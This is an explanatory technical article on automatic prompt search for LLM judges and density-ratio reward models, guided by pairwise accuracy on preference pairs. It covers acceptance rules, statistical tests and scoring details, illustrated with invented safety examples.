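# Automatic prompt search guided by accuracy on preference data

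## Preference pairs, automatic scorers and the guidelines that steer them

Automatic prompt search guided by accuracy on preference data is a method for improving the instructions given to a language model that judges which of two answers is better. One model proposes a new instruction. The judging model then uses it to choose between pairs of answers that people have already compared, and the instruction stays in the prompt only if the model's choices match theirs more often than before. The search changes only the text of the prompt, not the weights of either model.

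The data consists of preference pairs. Each pair is a user request with two answers, one labelled chosen (better) and one labelled rejected (worse). In an invented example from the safety domain, a user writes that her flatmate has become secretive and asks how to read the flatmate's messages without being noticed. Answer A politely refuses, on the grounds that secretly reading someone's messages is a breach of trust and in many places a crime, and suggests two better ways to raise the subject. Answer B opens with a line about privacy, then gives practical steps for mirroring a messaging account to a second device. An annotator marks A as chosen and B as rejected.

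### Who labels the pairs, and what a label means

Most annotators are paid workers. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) describes a safety dataset from Peking University for which 28 full-time crowdworkers, paid an estimated 8 to 9 dollars an hour, worked alongside AI models to label 166,800 pairs. Developers use such labels for training, either by fitting a reward model that predicts which answer people prefer or by adjusting the chat model directly towards chosen answers. They also use them for evaluation. RewardBench, a public benchmark of 2,850 pairs, measures how often an automatic judge picks the answer that people chose.

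"Chosen" means only that an answer was better than the other one in its pair. Lambert (2026) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that both answers may be correct, or both may be wrong. This matters a good deal in safety data. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) had a GPT-4o-mini judge classify every answer in PKU-SafeRLHF as safe or unsafe. The judge classified 82.2% of the chosen answers as unsafe; they were just less harmful than the alternatives. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, 87.2% of the rejected answers were safe, because annotators had often rejected an answer for being unhelpful.

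The label therefore depends on the criterion. *Safe RLHF* (2023) contains an example in which one answer wins on helpfulness and the other on harmlessness, and the flatmate pair could easily split the same way. Labels on borderline answers also depend on the written policy. In *CourtGuard* (2026), safety labels on PKU-SafeRLHF flipped under a different policy, mainly where an answer presented harm-relevant facts in a neutral tone. Even people who share a criterion disagree. Crowdworkers for *BeaverTails* (2023), a related dataset, agreed with one another on 62% of helpfulness comparisons and 61% of harmlessness comparisons, where chance agreement would be 50%.

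### Why a prompted model does the labelling

Price is the main reason to have a model label preference pairs instead of people. Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten dollars, while a label from a model such as GPT-4o costs less than a cent. At those rates, a hundred thousand pairs cost at least $100,000 to label with people and under $1,000 with a model. Human labels also take weeks to obtain, because they involve contracts, instructions and delivery in batches.

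Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while model labels have low noise and high bias. This is part of why prompt search is plausible, since an instruction may well correct an error that the model makes consistently, though it can't do much about random ones.

The scorer is a prompted model, or pair of models, that makes the decision in place of the annotator. One common kind, the LLM judge, reads the two answers together or one at a time and gives its verdict in text. Another, the density-ratio reward, compares how probable an answer is under a better-aligned model and a less-aligned one.

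Either kind of scorer works from a prompt, which can contain guidelines. A guideline is one natural-language instruction about what counts as a better answer. Lambert reprints a widely copied judge prompt from the chat benchmark MT-Bench. The prompt's guidelines are that the judge should weigh helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and should ignore the order of the answers, their length and the names of the assistants. Anthropic's constitutional AI, from 2022, used guidelines in training by having a model compare two answers against principles that people had written.

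The MT-Bench list has no item about harm. A judge that followed it on the flatmate pair could reasonably pick answer B, which is more relevant to the request and more detailed.

### One prompt for every domain

Xu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Dr. SoW*, argue that this problem is general. The priority may be avoiding risk when labelling safety data, correctness and readability when labelling code, and logical consistency when labelling mathematics. They tested one density-ratio reward, built from two 7-billion-parameter Mistral models, on RewardBench, first with no instructions and then with three domain prompts, each made up of guidelines and worked examples. The scores are the percentages of pairs in which the chosen answer received the higher reward.

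| Prompt | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instructions | 92.2 | 60.5 | 82.4 | 73.8 |
| Safety | 88.3 | 61.8 | 91.0 | 87.7 |
| Code and mathematics | 91.6 | 60.1 | 89.9 | 89.7 |
| Hard chat | 89.1 | 69.7 | 89.1 | 85.9 |

Each domain prompt scores highest of the four in its own column, and ordinary chat does best with no instructions. But the table doesn't show that every domain needs its own prompt. The code prompt raises the safety score to 89.9, about a point below the safety prompt's score, so most of the gain there comes from having a detailed prompt rather than the safety prompt in particular. Only hard chat benefits much from its own prompt, which scores nearly 8 points higher there than any other.

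A mismatched prompt can do further harm when a model is trained on the scorer's labels. Xu and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs that their scorer had labelled. Giving the scorer the code prompt for every request, instead of no instructions, lowered the trained model's win rate from 39.9% to 36.0% on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2 (corrected for answer length) and from 34.6% to 30.4% on ArenaHard. Using the prompt for each request's own domain gave 40.7% and 37.4%. Using the safety prompt for every request lowered the AlpacaEval 2 win rate to 30.0% but raised the ArenaHard win rate to 39.4%, with much longer answers.

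### How one guideline flips a verdict

A search for guidelines starts from a seed prompt, which is short and says almost nothing about quality. Xu and colleagues used "You are a helpful AI assistant." Suppose that under this prompt the scorer picks answer B for the flatmate pair, because B helps with what the user asked. Now add one guideline:

*Prefer the answer that gives no practical help with secretly monitoring another person, even if the other answer is more complete.*

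The scorer picks A and agrees with the annotator. Neither answer has changed, and neither has the model.

That evidence alone does not justify keeping the guideline. In a second invented pair, a user suspects that an ex-partner has put tracking software on her phone and asks how to check. The chosen answer explains how, and the rejected one is a refusal. The guideline above should not change the scorer's choice on this pair. A cruder one, such as "prefer the answer that declines to discuss surveillance", would correct the scorer's choice on the first pair but make it choose wrongly on the second.

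The flip may also be due to chance. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports how often a judge's verdict on the same question flipped. For GPT-4o-mini, the rate ranged from 0% on several questions to 46% on one about coding. A single changed verdict on a pair like the coding one is almost no evidence of a real change.

For both reasons the search relies on pairwise accuracy, the share of preference pairs on which the scorer prefers the chosen answer. Say a developer has 1,000 labelled safety pairs. She puts 700 in a tuning set, which the search uses to score every candidate guideline. She holds out the other 300 as a test set and uses them only once, to score the winning guideline after the search has ended. She needs the test set because the search selected that guideline for its score on the tuning pairs, which was possibly helped by luck and will tend to be too high.

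*A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) uses 100 to 300 labelled examples for prompt search. The proposer (the language model that writes the candidate prompts) learns from failures on half of these examples, and the other half is used to choose between candidates. A separate test set is used only for the final evaluation. Kumar and colleagues, who train weights instead of prompts, split their pairs roughly 70/10/20 into training, validation and test sets.

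PKU-SafeRLHF has 166,800 pairs but only 44,600 distinct requests, or nearly four pairs per request, so splitting the pairs at random would put the same requests in both the search and held-out sets. A guideline that happened to suit those requests would then appear to generalise. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) avoids this with 1,610 held-out preference pairs that share no source question with its pilot data.

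### Three ways to adapt a scorer

The oldest way to fit a scorer to a domain is to write the guidelines by hand. This requires almost no computation and, in principle, no labels, though a careful author will want a few dozen labeled pairs to check the draft against. The author needs to know the domain and have some feel for how models respond to instructions.

Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy*, had four small open models rate a shopping chatbot's replies, first with a short rubric and then with the longer guideline the human annotators had used. They measured agreement with people by Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. On toxicity, the longer guideline helped all four models and raised alpha for Qwen 3.5 9B from −0.398 to 0.757. On bias and personalisation, it helped some models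 and hurt others, so even the annotators' own instructions don't reliably improve a model's agreement with people.

Hand-written criteria are also quick to change. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two open models that read a developer's written policy along with the content to classify, and recommends them where harms are new or changing, or where labelled samples are scarce. A revised policy takes effect at once, but the models must still be able to apply it correctly. In OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the larger model was given several policies at once and got the labels right under all of them in 46.3% of cases, compared with 32.5% for the model OpenAI had fine-tuned to produce it.

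Fine-tuning, at the other end, changes the scorer's weights (the numbers that training sets). It needs thousands of labels, training hardware and people who can run it, and Xu and colleagues object that each new domain requires all of this again. It can improve accuracy, though. OpenAI concedes that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still beat a model that reasons from the written policy.

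Janusko and colleagues tested soft prompts, a lighter relative of fine-tuning that trains 32 vectors placed in front of the text and leaves all the model's weights frozen. They trained on 9,615 labelled replies and tested on 1,941, and the soft prompts beat both the short rubric and the full guideline. The margin is slightly inflated because the headline figure for each model comes from whichever of two training variants scored better on the test set. The vectors don't correspond to words, so nobody can read them to find out what the judge now rewards.

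Automatic search learns from labelled data, as fine-tuning does, but produces sentences that a person can read and edit, as hand-writing does. In *Automatic Prompt Optimization via Heuristic Search*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) make the usual case that manual prompting typically rests on intuition, while a search can explore alternatives systematically and with little human oversight. Xu and colleagues write that a search requires an initial prompt, a quality metric and labelled data from the domain. The target can be something other than pairwise accuracy. *SPLICE* (2026) applies a search to the rubric of a judge that gives each answer six scores, with rank correlation against human ratings as the target. The resulting rubric contained four calibration strategies that the seed rubric lacked.

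Five rounds of the search, with ten candidates each scored on all 700 tuning pairs, require 35,000 verdicts, which cost less than $350 at Lambert's price for a model's label. Human labels for the developer's 1,000 pairs would cost between $1,000 and $10,000. The labels are therefore the main expense unless a suitable public dataset exists, and a developer who has to buy them could spend the same money on an expert's time.

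Writing guidelines and searching for them also overlap. A person who drafts a guideline, checks it on some labelled pairs and rewrites it is running a slow search by hand, with fewer candidates than an automatic search but probably better ones. Here, "hand-written guidelines" are those that people composed, whether or not they tested them on data, and the "searched prompt" is the one that the automatic search returns. Both are a few sentences of text given to the same scorer, so a developer can swap one for the other and compare them on the same held-out pairs to see when the search gives a better scorer.

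## The search loop and greedy acceptance

Xu and colleagues used their search to find safety guidelines for their density-ratio reward, though the loop works with any scorer. They describe it in a short appendix and credit the idea to a 2024 paper by D'Oosterlinck and colleagues on multi-label classification.

1. Score the seed prompt on the tuning set. The seed is now the current prompt.
2. Have the proposer write N candidate guidelines.
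3. Add each candidate in turn to the current prompt, and score each extended prompt on the tuning set.
4. If the best extended prompt scores higher than the current prompt, make it the current prompt.
5. Go back to step 2, unless the round brought no improvement or the search has reached its maximum number of rounds. In that case, return the current prompt.

In the pseudocode below, `accuracy(p)` is the pairwise accuracy of prompt p on the tuning set, and R is the maximum number of rounds.

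```
current = seed
best = accuracy(seed)
repeat up to R times:
    candidates = N guidelines from the proposer
    c = the candidate with the highest accuracy(current + c)
    if accuracy(current + c) > best:
        best = accuracy(current + c)
        current = current + c
    else:
        stop
return current
```

The `if` line implements greedy acceptance. It checks only the gain in the current round, and the loop never removes a guideline or returns to an earlier prompt. A tie counts as a failure.

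Xu and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the proposer and PKU-SafeRLHF for the preference pairs. Their searched prompt is the seed followed by two guidelines. One is to avoid answers that could spread hate, incite violence or promote stereotypes, and to redirect the question instead. The other is to engage in respectful, evidence-based dialogue, and it includes several more instructions in the same sentence. Presumably the search accepted a candidate twice and then stopped.

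The appendix omits four settings needed to repeat the search: the number of candidates per round, the maximum number of rounds, the size of the tuning set, and the text the proposer receives to write a guideline. The first two determine how many chances the search had to find a prompt that scored well by luck. The size of the tuning set determines whether a one-point gain can be distinguished from noise. The tuning set was almost certainly a sample of the 166,800 pairs, since scoring even 16 prompts on all of them would take nearly 2.7 million verdicts. A proposer that receives the pairs the scorer got wrong can write much more specific guidelines than one that receives only the current prompt.

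Other published searches give little help in guessing the missing values because their settings vary widely. *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* stops after three rounds. *Prompt Smart, Pay Less* (2025) uses ten rounds of ten candidates. *No Loss, No Gain* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses one candidate per round but allows 80 rounds.

### A worked run

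A hypothetical run uses 200 tuning pairs and five candidates per round. With the seed prompt, the scorer picks the chosen answer in 120 pairs, or 60%.

| Round | Score to beat | Candidates' scores | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 131, 127, 122, 120, 114 | Append the best |
| 2 | 131 | 136, 133, 131, 128, 125 | Append the best |
| 3 | 136 | 135, 134, 132, 130, 127 | Stop |

Round 1 selects "Prefer the answer that gives no practical help with harming or deceiving another person", which corrects the scorer on 19 pairs and introduces errors on 8 others. Round 2 selects "Do not prefer a refusal when the user is trying to protect themselves", which corrects 9 pairs and introduces errors on 4. The best candidate in round 3 is "Prefer the answer that suggests a lawful alternative." Adding it gets 135 pairs right, one fewer than the current prompt, so the search stops and returns the seed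 prompt with the first two guidelines added. Tuning accuracy rises from 60% to 68%.

The search scores the seed once and then 15 extended prompts, which makes 16 scorings of 200 pairs each, or 3,200 judged pairs. In general, a search with n pairs, N candidates per round and R completed rounds requires n(1 + NR) judged pairs. At Lambert's price for a model's label, this run costs under $32. Round 3 accounts for nearly a third of that cost and shows only that none of the new candidates helps.

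An LLM judge that reads both answers together may favour whichever comes first. Judging each pair in both orders to guard against this takes 6,400 verdicts. A density-ratio reward scores each answer separately, so order doesn't matter, but each pair takes four probability calculations (two answers under two models).

The count of 16 assumes that the search stores the current prompt's score instead of recomputing it each round. *promptolution* (2025), a software library for prompt search, caches scores by default. Caching is harmless for a density-ratio reward, which gives the same score every time, but an LLM judge can give a different verdict when it is run again on the same input. If the prompt that scored 136 would usually score 132, the search stopped too early, because two round 3 candidates scored above 132.

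### What follows from appending greedily

The search discards every extension that fails to raise the recorded tuning score, so that score never falls. This is the rule's main attraction, because a developer can leave the search running and know that the result's measured score on the tuning pairs will be at least as high as the seed's. The rule does not guarantee this for any other pairs.

The prompt can only grow, and each accepted guideline adds text that the scorer must process for every pair it judges from then on. More guidelines are also not always better. When Xu and colleagues added their own safety guidelines to the seed one at a time, the fifth lowered the RewardBench safety score from 91.6 to 87.8. A greedy search would reject a guideline like that if the tuning pairs showed the same drop. But it couldn't delete an earlier guideline that a newly accepted one had made redundant.

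Early choices also limit later ones. Suppose the winner of round 1 had been "Prefer the answer that refuses", which could well score 131 on a tuning set full of harmful requests. That rule would favor the wrong answer when a user wants to find tracking software on her own phone. The search can't replace the rule with a more precise one. It can only append an exception that partly contradicts it, and the scorer then has to reconcile the two. The candidate that scored 127 might have been a better starting point, but the search never extends it.

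Finally, the search misses guidelines that help only in combination. Consider these two:

- "Decide first whether the request is protective, meaning that it concerns the user's own device or account, or intrusive."
- "For a protective request prefer the more complete answer, and for an intrusive one prefer the safer answer."

The sorting instruction alone gives the scorer no basis for changing a verdict, so it scores about 120. The preference instruction alone relies on two words that the prompt hasn't defined, and it may do no better. Together they might score 140, but greedy acceptance rejects each one in round 1 and never tries the pair.

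The hand-written guidelines of Xu and colleagues provide a mild but real example of this problem. The average RewardBench score across all four domains was 80.1 with the seed prompt, 79.0 after the first guideline and 81.7 after the third. A greedy search that tried these guidelines one at a time in that order, using that average as its metric, would have stopped at the first. The problem is less serious when a candidate can contain several instructions, as the long second guideline in their searched prompt does, because the proposer can then add instructions that depend on each other in one step.

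### Asking for more than a higher score

In the worked run, a candidate that scored 137 in round 3 would have entered the prompt with a gain of only one pair. The simplest remedy is to require a minimum margin. In *HERO*, Lu, Ossowski and colleagues (2026) do this when searching for prompts that help a model write programs. They run the candidate and the current prompt on the same examples and count +1 for each example the candidate fixes, −1 for each it breaks and 0 for the rest. The candidate replaces the current prompt only if the average exceeds the margin.

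With a margin of three percentage points, or six pairs out of 200, the worked run accepts the first guideline, which gained 11 pairs, and rejects the second, which gained 5. If the search stops there, it has judged 2,200 pairs and returns a prompt that scored 131. It is unclear whether this prompt is better than the greedy result, because the second guideline's gain of 2.5 points has a standard error of about 1.8, and 200 pairs are too few to show whether the gain was real.

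*SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed margin with a statistical test. It studies agents that edit their own skill documents, which are files of instructions, but each test item is either right or wrong, as a preference pair is. Let w be the number of items that an edit fixes and ℓ the number that it breaks. Items with the same outcome before and after carry no information about the edit. If the edit made no difference overall, each changed item would be equally likely to be a fix or a break. The one-sided exact McNemar test therefore computes the probability of getting at least w heads in w + ℓ fair coin tosses.

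Five fixes and three breaks fail the test because chance alone does that well 36% of the time, while eight fixes and no breaks pass, at 0.4%. In the worked run, the first guideline (19 fixes, 8 breaks) has a p-value of 0.026 and passes at the usual threshold of 0.05. The second (9 fixes, 4 breaks) has a p-value of 0.13 and fails. It would have passed if the same net gain of five pairs had come from 5 fixes and no breaks (p = 0.03), or if the same proportions had held on a tuning set twice as large (18 fixes, 8 breaks, p = 0.04). A strict test therefore requires more labels or rejects some small improvements that are real.

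Even these p-values are too favourable. The test is valid for one candidate picked in advance, but the search takes the best of five. Dividing the threshold by five to allow for this lowers it to 0.01, and the first guideline then fails too. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they reuse the same validation items at every step and so don't control the error rate of the whole search.

Their rule can also give broken items more weight than fixed ones, and it caps the share of previously correct items that an edit may break. Counting each broken item twice would cut the first guideline's gain from 11 to 3, far too little to pass the test. The extra weight makes sense for an agent already in use, where people notice when something stops working. For a scorer that labels new training data, a wrong label does the same harm whether or not an earlier prompt would have got it right, so equal weights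 seem more natural.

Wang and colleagues tested the rule on five benchmarks with four models, changing only the acceptance rule. In all 20 combinations, the final score was higher than with the simple rule of keeping any edit that raises the total, by 8.73 points on average. On LiveMath with DeepSeek-V4, it rose from 34.15 to 48.78. The share of already solved items that an accepted edit broke fell from 36.5% to 0%, but the final scores are better evidence because a rule that accepted no edits would also achieve 0%.

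The paired comparison without the significance test accounted for 6.20 of the 8.73 points of improvement. Having more fixes than breaks means having a higher total, so this version can differ from the simple rule only through the extra penalty and the cap on breaks. The result is therefore better evidence for protecting what already works than for statistical caution. It also comes from agent tasks on which the simple rule did a great deal of damage. On SearchQA, accepted edits broke only 2.4% to 5.9% of solved items, so the new rule had less damage to prevent.

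*Prompt2Skill* (2026) uses a more lenient acceptance rule. The number of fixes minus the number of breaks, scaled by the number of changed items, must be at least 1. Under the standard scaling, which divides by the square root of the number of changed items, both accepted guidelines in the worked run would pass, with scores of 2.1 and 1.4. The method is stricter about data, using a fresh batch of examples each round so that the search can't tailor its prompt to one set. The worked run would then need 600 labelled pairs instead of 200, and the search would have to score the current prompt again on each new batch.

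### Keeping several prompts and validating fewer

A search can also carry several prompts forward instead of choosing one each round. *Prompt Smart, Pay Less* keeps the best three from each round and builds the next round's candidates on them. In the worked run, the prompts that scored 131, 127 and 122 would all be kept after round 1, and the final prompt might be built on the one that scored 127. If each kept prompt gets five new candidates, three rounds take 36 scorings, or 7,200 judged pairs, which is more than twice as many as the greedy search needs. This method can still miss guidelines that work only together. For example, a sorting instruction that changes nothing on its own would score 120, come fourth and be dropped.

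Lu and colleagues instead keep an archive of every candidate that clears the margin. The search continues from the best one, and at the end they score the whole archive on separate examples and return the highest-scoring prompt. An earlier prompt can still be chosen if later additions suited only the examples used for acceptance. Their full scheme uses three sets of data: one for the proposer to work from, one for accepting candidates and one for the final choice. Where a dataset was too small to split three ways, they reused the acceptance set for the final choice.

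They also save evaluations by not scoring every candidate in full. They score all candidates on a first chunk of examples, then score the current leader on the next chunk. They score its strongest rival on another chunk only if an optimistic estimate of its gain exceeds the margin. In the worked run, scoring five candidates on 40 pairs and only the best two on the other 160 would take 520 judged pairs per round instead of 1,000, and 1,760 instead of 3,200 for the whole run. With only 40 pairs, however, the best candidate could score poorly by chance and be dropped. The prompts that Lu and colleagues found raised the share of correct programs by 7.6 points over the initial prompt across four benchmarks. That gain reflects their whole search, including detailed feedback from running the programs, not just the acceptance rule.

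Zhou and Cheng (2026), in *Explore More, Validate Less*, go further and remove full validation from the search loop. They check each new prompt on just three training examples, at least one of which its parent got wrong. A prompt that beats its parent's saved score on those three joins a pool and can become a parent itself. When the pool reaches 100 prompts, they fully validate 20 of them and return the best. With 300 validation examples, this final step takes 6,000 evaluations, compared with 9,000 for the 30 validations they allowed GEPA, a widely used prompt optimiser.

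Three examples are a very weak filter, because a scorer that is nearly guessing on a pair its parent got wrong will often get it right the next time, even if the new prompt is no better. Even so, on five benchmarks with two models, choosing the 20 prompts at random improved on the initial prompt in eight of ten cases. A small neural network that chose them by predicted score and novelty improved on it in all ten, but beat random choice in only five. So a large and varied pool may matter more than clever selection from it.

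The saving of a third also applies only to validation. Zhou and Cheng timed their search against 20 rounds of GEPA, with 20 full validations each, and their search was faster in eight of ten cases. On SuperGPQA with the Qwen model, it took 140 minutes to GEPA's 128 because building the pool took longer. Verdicts on preference pairs are cheap, so running fewer validations saves relatively little money.

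### Accepting a worse prompt on purpose

In round 3 of the worked run, the greedy rule rejects a prompt that scores 135 because the score to beat is 136, although a difference of one pair in 200 is well within the noise. Simulated annealing, an optimisation method, sometimes accepts the lower score so that the search can leave a dead end. In its standard form, it accepts a drop of d with probability e^(−d/T), where T is a "temperature" that falls over time. It accepts a one-pair drop 61% of the time at a temperature of 2, and 14% of the time at 0.5. If it accepts the prompt that scored 135, the search continues from a prompt with three guidelines, and the developer should save the one that scored 136 in case the search finds nothing better.

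*Plum* (Pan, Xing and colleagues, 2023) compared annealing with hill climbing, the greedy rule, on eight yes-or-no classification tasks. The two methods differ by one line of code. With GPT-2 Large and a 45-minute limit, annealing scored 53.9% and hill climbing 53.8%. With a small GPT-3 model, hill climbing scored 56.3% and annealing 54.9% when calls to the model were unlimited, but under a cap of 8,000 calls annealing scored 56.9% and hill climbing 55.2%. I would not choose annealing on this evidence, because the differences are small and in opposite directions, the models barely beat guessing, and the searches edited phrases at random instead of having a capable model write guidelines. The best method for the GPT-3 model, at nearly 60% with or without the cap, stored past prompts and recombined their parts.

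A more cautious version accepts a small loss on one set of data if another set shows a gain. *IF-MAP* (2026), which optimises prompts for groups of cooperating agents, allows the average loss on its optimisation set to worsen by less than 0.005 if the validation set improves by enough to outweigh it. If the loss is the error rate, one more wrong pair out of 200 raises it by exactly 0.005, so the candidate that scored 135 would be rejected. A tolerance this small has an effect only on larger sets or with a finer-grained measure than right or wrong.

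### Replacing text instead of appending it

Shi and colleagues keep greedy acceptance but remove the rule that the prompt can only grow. Their proposer rewrites the prompt, and the new version replaces the old one only if it scores higher on a validation set. After five rejections in a row, the proposer compresses the prompt by merging repeated points and generalizing narrow instructions. The compressed version becomes the current prompt regardless of its score, so the current prompt's score can fall at this step.

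Shi and colleagues print the history of one search, for a task in which the model decides whether one statement follows from another. Three accepted edits raised the score from 89.3 to 94.6. The next candidates added finer distinctions, about conditional clauses and about opinion versus fact, and scored 92.9 and 91.1. The loop of Xu and colleagues, which tries one candidate per round, would have stopped at the first of these, but this search continued. At step 9 it compressed the prompt to one short instruction, which still scored 94.6, and at step 13 an edit to that version reached 96.4. The gaps between these scores suggest a validation set of 56 examples, in which case each accepted edit gained a net of one example. The history illustrates the method clearly but is weak evidence that any single edit improved the prompt.

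Shi and colleagues also ran the search without compression on TREC, which involves sorting questions by type. It improved early and then stalled. The full method scored 94.2 and cost $2.80, while four other searches scored 85.4 to 90.6 and cost $3.60 to $10.50. All these scores are probably somewhat high, because for each method the researchers tested the prompts with the best validation scores and reported the best test result.

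In the worked run, round 3 has exactly five rejections. The search would then compress the two guidelines instead of stopping, producing something like "Prefer the answer that gives no practical help with harming or deceiving others, but do not treat self-protection as harm." Checking this takes one more scoring, or 200 judged pairs. Even if the score stays at 136, the developer has a shorter prompt and a new place to search from. For a search that otherwise appends greedily, this looks like the useful addition that requires the least extra scoring.

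### Having no gate

Some searches accept every rewrite. *Bi-Level Prompt Optimization for Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (Pan, Kan and colleagues, 2026) tunes prompts for judges that rate images, comparing their ratings with human labels. Each round, a model reads up to ten of the judge's errors and rewrites the prompt, and the new version replaces the old one even if it doesn't score higher. The search is limited to five rounds because nearly every run had converged by then. With Qwen2.5-VL-32B as the judge, accuracy at telling safe images from unsafe ones rose from 67% to 82%, so a search can find better prompts without requiring each rewrite to improve the score.

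Without an acceptance gate, a bad rewrite can become the basis for everything after it. In the worked run, the prompt that scored 135 would replace the one that scored 136. That loss is small, but a longer run could lose much more. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, Mitra and Mahmud (2026) limit the damage by continuing from every rewrite but returning the one with the best validation score. This protects the final choice, but the search may still spend most of its rounds building on poor prompts. When Shi and colleagues removed their gate on TREC and kept everything else, the search repeatedly settled on worse prompts.

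## Accuracy on chosen-rejected pairs as the objective

The search keeps or discards a guideline on the strength of one number, the pairwise accuracy of the extended prompt. For a prompt p and a tuning set of n preference pairs, the formula is:

```
accuracy(p) = (c1 + c2 + ... + cn) / n
```

Each pair contributes c = 1 if the scorer prefers the chosen answer, 0 if it prefers the rejected one, and 0.5 if it scores them equally. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) uses this rule, which comes from RewardBench. A random guess also earns 0.5 on average, so replacing ties with guesses doesn't raise a prompt's expected accuracy.

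An LLM judge sometimes produces a verdict that a program can't read, for example when it refuses to judge or ignores the required format. Dropping those pairs is a mistake, because a guideline could then raise the score by making the judge give unreadable verdicts on hard pairs. Suppose the judge gets 150 of 200 pairs right and 40 wrong, and the other 10 verdicts are unreadable. Dropping the 10 pairs gives an accuracy of 78.9%, counting them as ties gives 77.5%, and counting them as wrong gives 75%. Either of the last two rules is defensible if it applies to every candidate. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) avoids the problem by reading the probabilities that the model assigns to "A" and "B" as its next word, so every pair yields a verdict. Not every commercial service provides these probabilities.

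Ties are common when a judge grades each answer separately. On a scale of 1 to 9, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o gave both answers the same grade in 17% of RewardBench pairs, and Llama-3.1-8B did so in 35%. These ties hide information, because a judge that outputs a 7 may have given 8 a probability of 30%. Averaging all the grades, weighted by their probabilities, keeps that information. On the pairs that Llama had tied, the average grade was higher for the chosen answer 69% of the time. Using the average for every pair raised Llama's accuracy from 72.2% to 79.3%, and the ties account for nearly all of that gain (35% of pairs times 19 points above chance is 6.7 points). In a search, single grades would also hide progress, since a guideline that shifts the judge's probabilities without changing any grade would leave the accuracy unchanged.

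### Judging each pair in both orders

If the chosen answer always came first in the tuning set, a guideline that made an LLM judge favour the first answer would look like an improvement. Shuffling the order removes this advantage on average, but each verdict still depends partly on the order the shuffle produced. Judging every pair in both orders deals with both problems.

Badshah and colleagues compared judging each pair in one random order with judging it in both orders, on 2,000 pairs from each benchmark. With both orders, they averaged the judge's two probabilities for each answer and picked the answer with the higher average. The figures are accuracies in percent.

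| Judge | Benchmark | One order | Both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | RewardBench | 75.7 | 80.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | PKU-SafeRLHF | 67.2 | 70.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | JudgeBench (hard reasoning) | 59.6 | 58.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | RewardBench | 85.0 | 87.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | PKU-SafeRLHF | 67.4 | 68.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | JudgeBench (hard reasoning) | 60.0 | 60.4 |

The benefit shrinks as the judge gets stronger. On RewardBench it was 5.0 points for the 7-billion-parameter model and 1.4 for Llama-3.1-70B. On JudgeBench the second order made little difference, presumably because the judges' main problem there is telling which answer is right.

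Another reason the safety figures are low is that Badshah and colleagues used the MT-Bench judge prompt, whose criteria don't mention harm. The larger model did no better than the smaller one. A guideline might fill this sort of gap in the prompt.

The way the two readings are combined can greatly affect accuracy. Suppose a judge gives answer A a probability of 0.9 when A comes first and 0.3 when it comes second. Counting each verdict separately gives one vote for A and one for B, a tie worth half a point. Averaging the probabilities first gives 0.6, a win for A. Wang and colleagues tested both methods with Llama-3.1-8B, which could choose either answer or declare a tie. Averaging first raised its accuracy on RewardBench from 56.7% to 73.1%. The accuracy of GPT-4o, whose two verdicts disagree much less often, rose from 88.1% to 88.4%.

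Other settings have effects of similar size. Llama-3.1-8B scored 79.3% when it graded answers separately without writing out its reasoning, 74.2% when it reasoned and then compared the two answers, and 68.6% when it compared them without reasoning. For GPT-4o, comparing the answers without reasoning was best, at 90.5%. Such differences could easily hide the effect of a guideline, so a developer should choose the settings before the search and keep them fixed.

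### The density-ratio reward

A density-ratio reward needs no verdict in words. Xu and colleagues define the reward of answer y to request x as the logarithm of a ratio of two probabilities:

```
r(x, y) = log [ P_strong(y | x) / P_weak(y | x) ]
```

P_strong is the probability that the better-aligned model would write exactly this answer, and P_weak is the same probability for the less-aligned model. The scorer prefers the answer with the higher reward. When the prompt contains guidelines g, both models receive them:

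```
r(x, y) = log [ P_strong(y | g, x) / P_weak(y | g, x) ]
```

Each of the two models only computes how likely it would be to write the answer, without comparing it to another, so the guidelines are written for an assistant that is about to reply. For example, "Prefer the answer that gives no practical help with secretly monitoring another person" becomes "Give no practical help with secretly monitoring another person."

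The invented log-probabilities below illustrate how that guideline could change the result for the flatmate pair. Answer A is the short refusal, and answer B is the longer reply with the instructions.

| Prompt | Answer | Strong model | Weak model | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | A | −120 | −126 | 6 |
| Seed | B | −300 | −308 | 8 |
| Seed and guideline | A | −108 | −119 | 11 |
| Seed and guideline | B | −318 | −321 | 3 |

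The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words), so longer answers nearly always have lower log-probabilities than shorter ones. The strong model's figures alone would therefore favour A under either prompt because A is short. Subtracting the weak model's figures removes most of this effect, and the scorer picks B by 8 to 6 with the seed prompt and A by 11 to 3 with the guideline.

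The guideline makes the refusal more likely under both models, by 12 for the strong one and 7 for the weak one, and only the difference of 5 counts toward the reward. A guideline therefore affects this scorer only to the extent that the better-aligned model responds to it differently from the weak one.

Xu and colleagues also tried using the same model with and without instructions, so that only the instructions differed. With safety instructions, this method reached 82.3% accuracy on RewardBench's safety pairs but only 50% to 58% in the other domains. The contrast between two different models seems to provide a general signal of quality that instructions alone do not.

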